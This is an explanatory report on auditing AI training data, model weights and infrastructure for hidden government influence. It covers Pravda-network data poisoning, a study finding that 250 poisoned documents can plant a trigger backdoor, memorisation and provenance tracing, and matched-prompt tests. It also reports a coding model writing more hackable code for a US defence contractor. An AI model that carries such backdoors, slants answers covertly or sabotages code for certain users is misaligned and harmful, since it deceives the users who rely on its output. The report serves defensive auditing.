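# Auditing AI training data, model weights and computing infrastructure for hidden state influence

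## What hidden state influence is and where it can enter an AI system

Hidden state influence is an undisclosed effect on an AI system's content or behaviour that serves a government and was caused by that government or someone it directs. The system may be a chatbot, a coding assistant or a model built into another product. The effect may be a slanted answer about a border dispute, or a security hole that appears only in code written for certain customers. A government could produce such effects through the text a model learns from, the model itself, or the chips and data centres that run it. It could act directly or through a company it has the power to compel.

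The word "undisclosed" excludes openly declared content rules. China publishes regulations for generative AI, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes the rules for domestically hosted services as unusually well developed on political censorship and monitoring. If such a service refuses to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, it is following a public rule. The boundary is not always this clear. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek "covertly manipulates" its results to fit party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Both descriptions can be true, because the law is public but an individual answer comes with no notice that the law shaped it. It seems sensible to treat a rule as disclosing only the effects it covers,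 and only to users who know which model they are talking to. For example, a rule about political speech would not disclose that a model writes insecure software for certain customers.

Ordinary national bias arises without anyone directing it. A model trained mostly on French newspapers, for example, will reflect French views on many topics. Bias is harder to tell apart from hidden influence when a state runs or censors the press, because official views then fill the web in that language whether or not any official has AI in mind. This is still ordinary bias unless someone published the material so that models would train on it, and auditors can seldom determine that intent from the text alone.

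Criminals can tamper with a model using the same methods as a state. The two cases differ in who ordered the tampering and who benefits, but that difference disappears when a government hires the criminals. Some odd behaviour is a training artefact, which is an unintended result of training.

### From the web crawl to the data centre

Developers train large language models on text that includes billions of web pages, collected by crawlers, which are programs that follow links and copy what they find. A state can influence this text without any access to the developer by publishing pages in bulk for crawlers to copy. Some researchers suspect the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin news sites, of doing this. Placing material where a developer will train on it, in order to change the resulting model, is called data poisoning.

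The developer then filters the crawl to remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. A government with power over the developer could add to the list of what gets removed. An auditor would struggle to detect this afterwards, because they would have to notice that documents once available on the web are missing from the data.

Pretraining turns the remaining text into a model. The training program feeds a passage to a neural network, which assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, so someone could hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor is behaviour deliberately built into a system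 that stays dormant until a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. A state could try to plant one through an order to the company, through an employee, or through poisoned data that survived the filter.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples written or graded by people or other models. It teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain tone, so it is the natural place to set a political line. The examples often come from outside suppliers, some of them foreign. A November 2026 report by two House committees on Chinese models in American companies cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. The committees present the figure as reported, not confirmed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI,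 House Says* (2026). A government can pressure suppliers as well as developers, so this trade could give the American government a way to influence Chinese models.

When releasing a model, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A government could stop the release (Webster has no doubt that Beijing is able to), or someone could alter the file on its way to the user. Ordinary cryptography helps users detect alteration. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and with a modern formula nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature joins the hash to a secret key, so a user can check that the key holder approved the file and that it has not changed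 since. Neither protects against a fault that was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

Other people then build derivatives by fine-tuning the published weights for a task, merging several models, or using distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The House Homeland Security Committee, joint publisher of the November report, warns that a model can pass into other products "without disclosing its origin". One of its cases is Composer 2, the main model in the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned Composer 2 was built on a model from China's Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified it.

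Experiments can test whether an influence survives this copying. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by the San Francisco company CTGT, which distilled a DeepSeek model into a new one focused on finance. CTGT compared teacher and student on 152 pairs of prompts, each pairing a question about China with a similar question that did not mention it, and had models from four American labs judge the answers. The student did not inherit the teacher's censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence for them, while the distilled model said that there was. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The result does not carry over to fine-tuned copies, because they start from the original model's weights rather than only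 its answers.

Training and everyday use both run on accelerators, chips that perform neural network arithmetic in parallel. Accelerators depend on firmware, low-level software that is stored on the device and runs before and beneath the operating system. Whoever controls the firmware could in principle interfere with the machine in ways that are difficult for the software above it to detect. Suspicion falls on American hardware as well as on China. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

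Many firms rent their accelerators from a cloud operator, which physically holds the machines and manages the software beneath the customer's. If the operator also supplies the model as a service, it can change the model, or the hidden instructions that accompany each request, from one day to the next. A foreign developer can't make such changes to a model once the customer has downloaded the weights. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China and leaves Beijing no interface to manipulate. The same essay, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, adds that a locally hosted model still carries the political positions it learned in training.

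### Composition, behaviour and cause

Auditors can ask what a system is made of, how it behaves, and who caused that behaviour. Each question requires different evidence, but people easily confuse them in public arguments about foreign AI.

Records and measurements can establish which datasets, earlier models and chips went into an AI system, but even a complete list would not settle how the system behaves. CTGT's student model, for example, had a Chinese teacher model but did not share its censorship. Inferring a system's composition from its behaviour is no safer. Albergotti asks what nationality to assign to an American model distilled from a Chinese model that was itself distilled from an American one. Asking such a model a few political questions would not reveal which models it was distilled from.

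Behavioural tests can show that a model does something, but not that it never does, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and testers may never try that trigger. When a test does find a behaviour, it doesn't establish the cause. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a case study from a company that sells modified models, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Auditors could not tell from the code whether an engineer acting on orders caused that difference or whether the model absorbed a hostile picture of American defence firms during training, which then affected unrelated work.

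Evidence of cause has to come largely from outside the model, such as an order, a payment, a witness, or a log of who changed which file. Even that would not establish an effect, because a ministry may have demanded a change that the engineers never made or that later training undid.

### What governments can demand of firms

Much of the suspicion rests on law because so little evidence of that kind is public. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to use the means they need at home and abroad. Article 14 allows them to require help from organisations and citizens, and anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution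 under Article 28. Article 17, which may matter more for data centres, lets officers requisition communications equipment and premises and, where necessary, set up facilities of their own.

The law also sets formal limits. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect individual rights, and Article 27 gives people a right to report abuses. But no article defines what "assistance" includes. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the resulting obligations "ill-defined and open-ended", which seems fair. The text neither mentions altering a product nor rules it out. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned businesses that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts (NCSC, 2023).

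China's 2023 generative AI regulation is a published rule for services offered to the public. Webster quotes its commitment to "equal emphasis on development and security". The regulation lets officials openly shape what models say, which accounts for much of the models' political behaviour without any secret order.

American law also contains compulsory powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government direct electronic communication service providers to help it target foreigners abroad. A court approved the programme yearly instead of issuing a separate order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the provision lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing directives continue until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides say that the court gave its latest one-year approval in March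 2026. A provider can challenge a directive before that court, and one that disobeys the court's order risks contempt. The orders are classified. In mid-November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to revive the programme through the annual defence bill. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends American legal demands to data that US providers store abroad.

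These American statutes concern access to communications and data. They do not authorize the state to change what a model tells its users, and surveillance alone is not hidden state influence as defined here. They still matter to an auditor because a provider may be required to help the state and barred from disclosing it, and because anyone who wants to alter a machine first needs access to it.

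In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the products of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. As Just Security recounts, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled cooperation with the intelligence services, and that the software's privileged access to users' systems was therefore an unacceptable risk however well the product performed. This is a judgement about what a state could do. It may be a reasonable basis for deciding what to buy, but it does not show that anyone has tampered with anything, and a foreign government could apply the same reasoning to an American cloud company.

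### Where the public record stands

There is little public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a commercial AI model. Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor in July 2026 that US officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models that could steal users' information, and that this fear "has never been established with any solid evidence".

Later publications have mostly added evidence on other points. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies in September of distilling American models on a large scale. This is an accusation of copying, so any influence would run from American models into Chinese ones. The House report of November 20 warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that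 ordinary evaluations may miss. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites independent research in which some of these models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts. Such research is evidence of how the models behave, but it doesn't establish the cause. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have information that outsiders cannot assess.

### A customer-service agent

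Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model from a developer in another country, fine-tunes it on its own support tickets, and runs it as a customer-service agent on rented accelerators. The agent reads customers' accounts, answers their questions and can issue refunds.

Airbnb's arrangement is similar. The company told the House investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accept that local hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

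The firm in the example knows its own tickets. It can compare the hash of its download with the one the developer published, and it can test the agent for as long as it likes. It does not know what the developer's crawl contained or what the filter removed, and it has little means of inspecting firmware on chips it does not own. The cloud company may not have examined the model either. Just Security notes that Microsoft's documentation describes the models Microsoft does not sell directly as ones that "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". If the firm becomes worried, it may not be able to replace the model quickly. DoorDash told the committees that swapping out one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

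A manager notices that customers from a particular country wait longer for refunds and get worse advice. The cause might be the foreign developer, its government, the cloud operator, or an unnoticed pattern in the firm's own old tickets.

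## Searching training data for state-linked text

The firm with the refund agent cannot see what its foreign supplier trained on, but it can search a source that many developers share. Common Crawl is a public archive that releases a new copy of part of the web about once a month, each containing roughly two billion pages. A corpus audit searches an archive like this, or a training dataset made from one, for text linked to a government, and then tests whether a model has learned from that text. The results are mainly evidence of what a model was trained on, not of how it behaves or who caused that behaviour.

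### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with a list of web domains that belong to governments or to outlets linked to them. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) built theirs from State Media Monitor, which rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. They had a language model suggest each outlet's web address and checked the suggestions by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses from 173 countries. The outlets range from independent public broadcasters to channels that a government runs outright, such as Russia's RT. A list like this covers only outlets with known ties to a state, so an auditor can search for a covert network only after someone has exposed it.

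Next, the auditor looks up the domains in the crawl. The raw archive shows what a developer could have collected, which may be far more than the developer kept after filtering. Li and colleagues therefore searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open datasets made by filtering and deduplicating Common Crawl. They found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, or 58 million if an article that recurs in several crawls is counted only once.

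State media made up 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. American outlets supplied the most, 15.7 million pages, followed by Russian outlets with 8.3 million. Among state media pages, the share from outlets under a government's editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking crawlers. From 2024, pages from independent outlets fell severalfold, while pages from controlled outlets changed much less. If this explanation is right, the mix of state media shifted sharply without any government trying to shift it. The share also varies with how outlets are labeled. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. Under the 2022 ratings, the share still rose from 33% to 82%,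 so the trend does not depend on that one decision.

The proportions are much higher in some smaller languages. State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, where other writing dilutes their share. A high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from independent broadcasters. The "controlled" label, which applies to 58.5% of the state media pages in Uyghur, doesn't identify a single government, because it now includes America's Radio Free Asia as well as Chinese outlets.

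The auditor then has to open some of the archived pages, because an indexed page may not contain the article's text. Some websites send an almost empty page with a program that fetches the text when a browser runs it. Common Crawl's software saves the page but doesn't run the program, so the index can list thousands of pages that contain no readable sentences.

The last step is a memorisation test. The auditor gives the opening of a known article to a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to chat. A model that was not trained on the article will usually write something plausible on the same topic. If the tested model instead reproduces the next several sentences word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, although the copy could have come from any site. Chat models are less suitable for this test because their later training changes how they respond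 to such prompts.

### DFRLab's search of Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), applied these steps to Russian and Chinese material. It focused mainly on the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites whose articles some researchers suspect are written for crawlers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the network is based in Moscow, began in April 2022 and has about 150 sites, which mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

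Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. DW reported that some Pravda pages get around 1,000 visitors a month, while RT's website gets more than 14.4 million visits. Researchers infer from this that the intended audience is software. DFRLab adds that the English-language site gives crawlers a detailed map of its pages, which makes it easy to copy in bulk. Ordinary publishers also provide such maps to attract search engines, so the map alone is weak evidence of intent. Axios reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark makes it more believable that the network aims to influence AI, but it does not establish that an official ordered it to do so. DFRLab describes the material as "state-adjacent".

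Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, to test what a model might do with such text. Llama could not be used to test this for Pravda articles, because its knowledge ends in December 2023 and the Pravda network published most of its articles after that.

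DFRLab therefore tested older material, a January 2023 article in which RT promoted a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023. When given the article's opening, Llama reproduced the rest almost verbatim. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason, which is plausible, although other sites may have carried the same text.

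By contrast, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, in time for Llama's training. Meta does its own filtering and deduplication, and may have discarded the pages.

The Chinese case was Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other labels. Many of its sites were in the index, but the pages that DFRLab opened contained no article text, and Llama reproduced no articles from them. The same sites also carried paid press releases as ordinary text, and Llama completed one of these almost verbatim. In that release, the state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War while President Biden was attending the 2023 Summit for Democracy.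 Llama also reproduced phone numbers from some of the firms' commercial announcements.

DFRLab's conclusion that the concentration of Pravda text in the archive will "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy looks too strong. Forty thousand pages are 0.002% of a single two-billion-page crawl, and DFRLab had no model on which to test their effect. The nearest comparison is Reliable Russian News, which had a quarter as many pages in the archive and left no recoverable trace. DFRLab acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. It also reports individual successes instead of a success rate across many articles, and it picked the RT piece partly because the biolabs story was so popular, which makes that result weak evidence about typical articles.

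However, the failed tests do not prove that Meta removed the text. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, ran a similar test on 965 documents from their own model's training data. They split each document in half, gave the model the first part, and compared its continuation with the real ending. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially, and most of those were translations or computer code, where the answer is fairly predictable anyway. One of the few ordinary texts was an Estonian medical document that appeared several times in the data. Their model has 30 billion weights against Llama's 405 billion, and larger models generally memorise more, so the rate may differ for Llama. But the test shows that a model can train on a document without being able to recite it, so Llama may have learned something from Reliable Russian News that a completion test would not detect.

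The audit seems to show that some state-linked text gets into training data, and that which text gets in depends a lot on luck and web design. Pravda could matter on obscure topics where little else exists, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight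 model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

This finding contradicted earlier work, which had measured poisoning as a percentage of the data and so implied that an attacker would need to plant more text as datasets grew. If the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant, the size of a crawl offers little protection, and a small percentage, such as the 0.002% cited above for Pravda, does not by itself show that planted text has little effect.

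The behaviour in the main experiment was very narrow, though. The models wrote gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger and behaved normally otherwise. Nothing else in the training data involved that trigger, so nothing contradicted the poisoned documents. A false story about Ukraine would sit in the same crawl as news reports, encyclopedia entries and fact checks that contradict it, and a propagandist wants the story to come up when people ask ordinary questions, without any trigger. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be applied to propaganda. It may be a better guide for a claim so obscure that no one else has written about it, but Souly and colleagues did not test claims of any kind.

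Experiments suggest that further training can weaken behavior planted in a model, although DFRLab also writes that a full retrain is the only fix once harmful content is in the weights. Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that a preference planted in pretraining weakened after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, and weakened most in the larger of their models. Those models had at most 1.3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

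### State-coordinated news in Chinese data

The best evidence that state media changes models comes from a case in which officials probably did not have models in mind. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China. Chinese officials script some news articles and have many outlets carry them, so a search by domain would miss copies on commercial sites. Waight and colleagues searched for the scripted wording instead.

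The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the method. The researchers took the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and broke each one into overlapping sequences of five words. They did the same with a collection of scripted news articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They then calculated the cosine similarity between documents, a score that is 0 when two texts share no sequences and 1 when they contain the same ones in the same proportions. If no sequence repeats within either text, the score is

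shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B).

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. For two articles of equal length, a score of 0.2 means that about a fifth of their five-word sequences are the same. That is far more than chance would produce, but low enough that matches can include articles that quote an official text at length and add their own reporting.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The rates were much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for those with keywords about plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. Li and colleagues searched the Chinese part of FineWeb-2 by domain and found only 0.2% state media. A domain search misses text copied to other sites, but this may not explain the whole gap because the datasets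 and source lists also differ.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorised text instead. They prompted the models with the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models supplied the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for general web text. This comparison improves on DFRLab's test because it gives a rough baseline.

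Waight and colleagues tested the effect of state-coordinated articles by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on them. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new version gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time on questions in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This test is much closer to propaganda than training a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. However, the articles were concentrated at the end of training, whereas a developer's crawl would mix them with a vast amount of other text.

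Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, compared replies in Chinese and English to questions about China's leaders and institutions. They rated the Chinese reply as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the main local language also favoured the government more where the press was less free. These results are correlations, and other features of a language's texts could contribute to them. The researchers wrote in Good Authority that none of their studies "individually could definitively prove our claim". Together, the studies are strong evidence that control of the press affects models through their training data.

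Chinese officials presumably scripted the articles for Chinese readers. Without evidence that they also meant to influence models, the effect counts as ordinary bias rather than hidden state influence. Waight and colleagues worry that any government that reads their results now has a reason to try to produce the effect deliberately.

### Chatbots that search the web

Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web before they answer. The software copies text from the pages it finds into the prompt alongside the user's question, and the model writes its reply from both. Because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, a chatbot can repeat a claim from a page that went online an hour ago and that no developer ever trained on. An operator can block a site from search results immediately, but this doesn't remove text the model has already learned.

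The most widely quoted figure about the Pravda network doesn't distinguish between the effects of training data and live search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to ITC.ua, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of cases, gave no answer in 18.22% and debunked it in 48.22%. Seven of them cited Pravda sites directly, which suggests that at least some of the false answers came from live search. NewsGuard's result doesn't show that Pravda has poisoned the models themselves, though it is often described as proof of this.

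Researchers at Manchester and Bern repeated the exercise a month later and got much lower numbers (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support the claim. Most of the others treated the link with some caution, although about a third of them presented Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

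Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for asking obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating claims that a chatbot repeated from claims that it flagged as false. Their own results depend just as much on the choice of questions. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five copied very specific claims found only in Pravda stories, and three dealt with well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 Pravda links, the very specific ones produced the other 20, and the well-known falsehoods produced none. The overall rate would therefore have risen with the share of obscure claims among the prompts. Neither 33% nor 5% is a measure of how often a chatbot will mislead an ordinary user.

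The researchers explain the pattern by data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a topic returns whatever exists, which is sometimes Pravda. They regard this as evidence against "grooming", the popular term for flooding the web to influence language models, because successful grooming should produce Pravda links across all sorts of questions. Their explanation fits the data well, but it is also compatible with grooming. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to invent stories that no reputable outlet covers, which would create a void and fill it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some voids artificially, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research group ISD, cites earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting such voids.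 The audit shows where chatbots cite Pravda, but it provides little evidence about what the network's owners intended or about training data.

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that leading chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, including times when they did not respond. Counted the same way, the March result would be about 52% rather than 33%, so the improvement is larger than the drop from 33% to 24% suggests, assuming the questions were equally hard.

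Euronews (2026) reported in July that chatbots were still citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported a false story about President Zelenskyy and cryptocurrency mining, citing the outlet's supposed investigation. A citation alone does not show whether a model found its source through search or learned it in training. An auditor can check by repeating the question with search turned off, or by asking about a story that first appeared after the model's training ended.

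Li and colleagues tested how retrieved articles affect a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. They asked four models which country 251 disputed territories belong to, in the languages of the countries that claim them, and varied the articles that the models could retrieve. With Wikipedia articles, the English answers agreed better with a reference also based on Wikipedia in seven of eight set-ups. With state media, agreement fell in eight of sixteen set-ups and rose in two. Answers diverged most across languages when a model was given English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate by the Wikipedia standard. The state-media set-ups gave the models no other sources, so they represent a bad case, and the models are now old. The results still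 suggest that the mix of sources matters as much as the presence of a suspicious one.

### Tracing an answer back to the data

The audits so far start with suspicious text and look for its effect. An auditor who already has a strange answer from a model will want to work backwards from it to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of the training data. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

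OLMoTrace first finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs word for word in the data, keeping the longest version of each. Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take too long, so the institute builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where a given phrase occurs are therefore next to each other, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion tokens.

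Most matches are useless because common phrases appear in many documents. To find the informative ones, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the words in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match it keeps and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of ordinary length.

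Suppose an OLMo model wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia". Li and colleagues found this wording in Russian state media, whereas Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed Crimea. OLMoTrace might return an RT article, but it might also return a historian's article that quotes the phrase to criticise it, or hundreds of pages that copied it from each other. Liu and colleagues warn against treating any retrieved document as the cause of an answer. To establish a cause, an auditor would have to estimate how the model would have turned out without the document. Existing methods estimate this from the adjustments that training made to the weights, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

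Paraphrase is another weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many files share. Matches would presumably break in the same way if a model reworded or translated a propaganda story, so an answer without a match may still draw heavily on a particular source.

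These searches require access to the training data. A company with a closed corpus could build the same index and let auditors query it without handing over the documents. An outsider can only search public collections that the company may or may not have used, and could not tell whether a match there reflected text in the company's training data.

### What filters miss and closed data hides

Developers can try to remove the state-linked text they know about. Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde describe one of the more thorough attempts, for a model that covers 34 European languages, including Russian. They removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and others restricted by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary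 and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the Russian web presents one side of them. That is reasonable, but the filter deletes text by Russian opponents of the war along with text by its supporters, and they concede that they may have lost cultural nuance. They also expect some propaganda to remain, and they have not tested the finished model for political bias. Part of the filter follows from European law, and the EU helped to fund the project, so this is a case of governments shaping a model's training data. The influence is not hidden, because Tilde published what it did. It would be much harder to defend a developer in any country that applied a similar filter on official instructions without disclosing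 it.

Blocking domains also fails when other sites repeat the text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources, which can carry a sanctioned outlet's claims onto pages that developers want to keep in their training data. Graf and colleagues point out that quality filters usually score a page as a whole, so a planted passage can survive on an otherwise respectable page. They suggest that developers handle readers' comments separately from the main text and compare copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Searching for matching wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch many republished articles, but none of these measures would reliably catch a false claim rewritten from scratch.

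When the data and the filters are both public, as with FineWeb, an auditor can rerun the filters to see which pages they removed. A search for propaganda can't find these deletions. With a closed corpus, the auditor can't check for deletions this way, count the state-linked text, or trace an answer back to it. If a model fails a memorisation test, the auditor also can't tell whether the developer removed the text or the model just can't recite it. Rules on documenting datasets may require developers to disclose some of this information, but a summary of sources doesn't let an auditor search the text itself.

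The firm with the refund agent, for example, could search Common Crawl for hostile material about the country whose customers wait longer for refunds. If its supplier has published the base model, the firm could also test whether the model has memorised any of that material. Memorisation would show that the supplier's model was trained on such material, but not that the material delayed any refunds.

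## Testing whether a model behaves differently by political context

The firm with the refund agent can run a matched-prompt test on the agent without seeing any training data. It takes an old refund request, changes only the customer's country, and sends both versions to the agent many times. If the agent approves 80% of the requests from one country and 65% from the other, and that gap is too large to be due to chance, the country is affecting the outcome. Auditors have used matched-prompt tests to check whether models answer political questions differently in different languages, and whether they write less secure software for some customers than for others.

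### How the test works

The auditor chooses a task and writes several prompts for it that differ in only one phrase. In coding tests, this phrase usually names the customer. It goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user writes to it. One version should name no customer, or a harmless one such as a football fan club. Another should use a close counterpart to the phrase suspected of changing the model's behaviour. For example, a test for bias against the United States should compare an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, because a model might write different code for any defence contractor.

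Language models pick each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce safe code on one attempt and unsafe code on the next. The auditor therefore repeats every prompt and compares failure rates, which will always differ a little by chance. If a model fails at rate p with one phrase and rate q with the other, over n answers each, the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n).

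If the phrase has no effect, the gap between the two versions' rates will exceed twice its standard error only about one time in twenty. With 100 answers per version, the gap between rates of 50% and 60% has a standard error of 7 points, so it could easily be noise. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error is about 2 points, and the same gap is very unlikely to be noise.

Test results can also depend on where the model runs. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a May 2025 test of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by the public project SpeechMap. SpeechMap got many errors from the commercial Qwen-Max and took them as a sign of an extra layer of censorship in the service. Auditors should run a downloaded copy to examine the weights, and test the service to learn what customers experience.

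### Political answers

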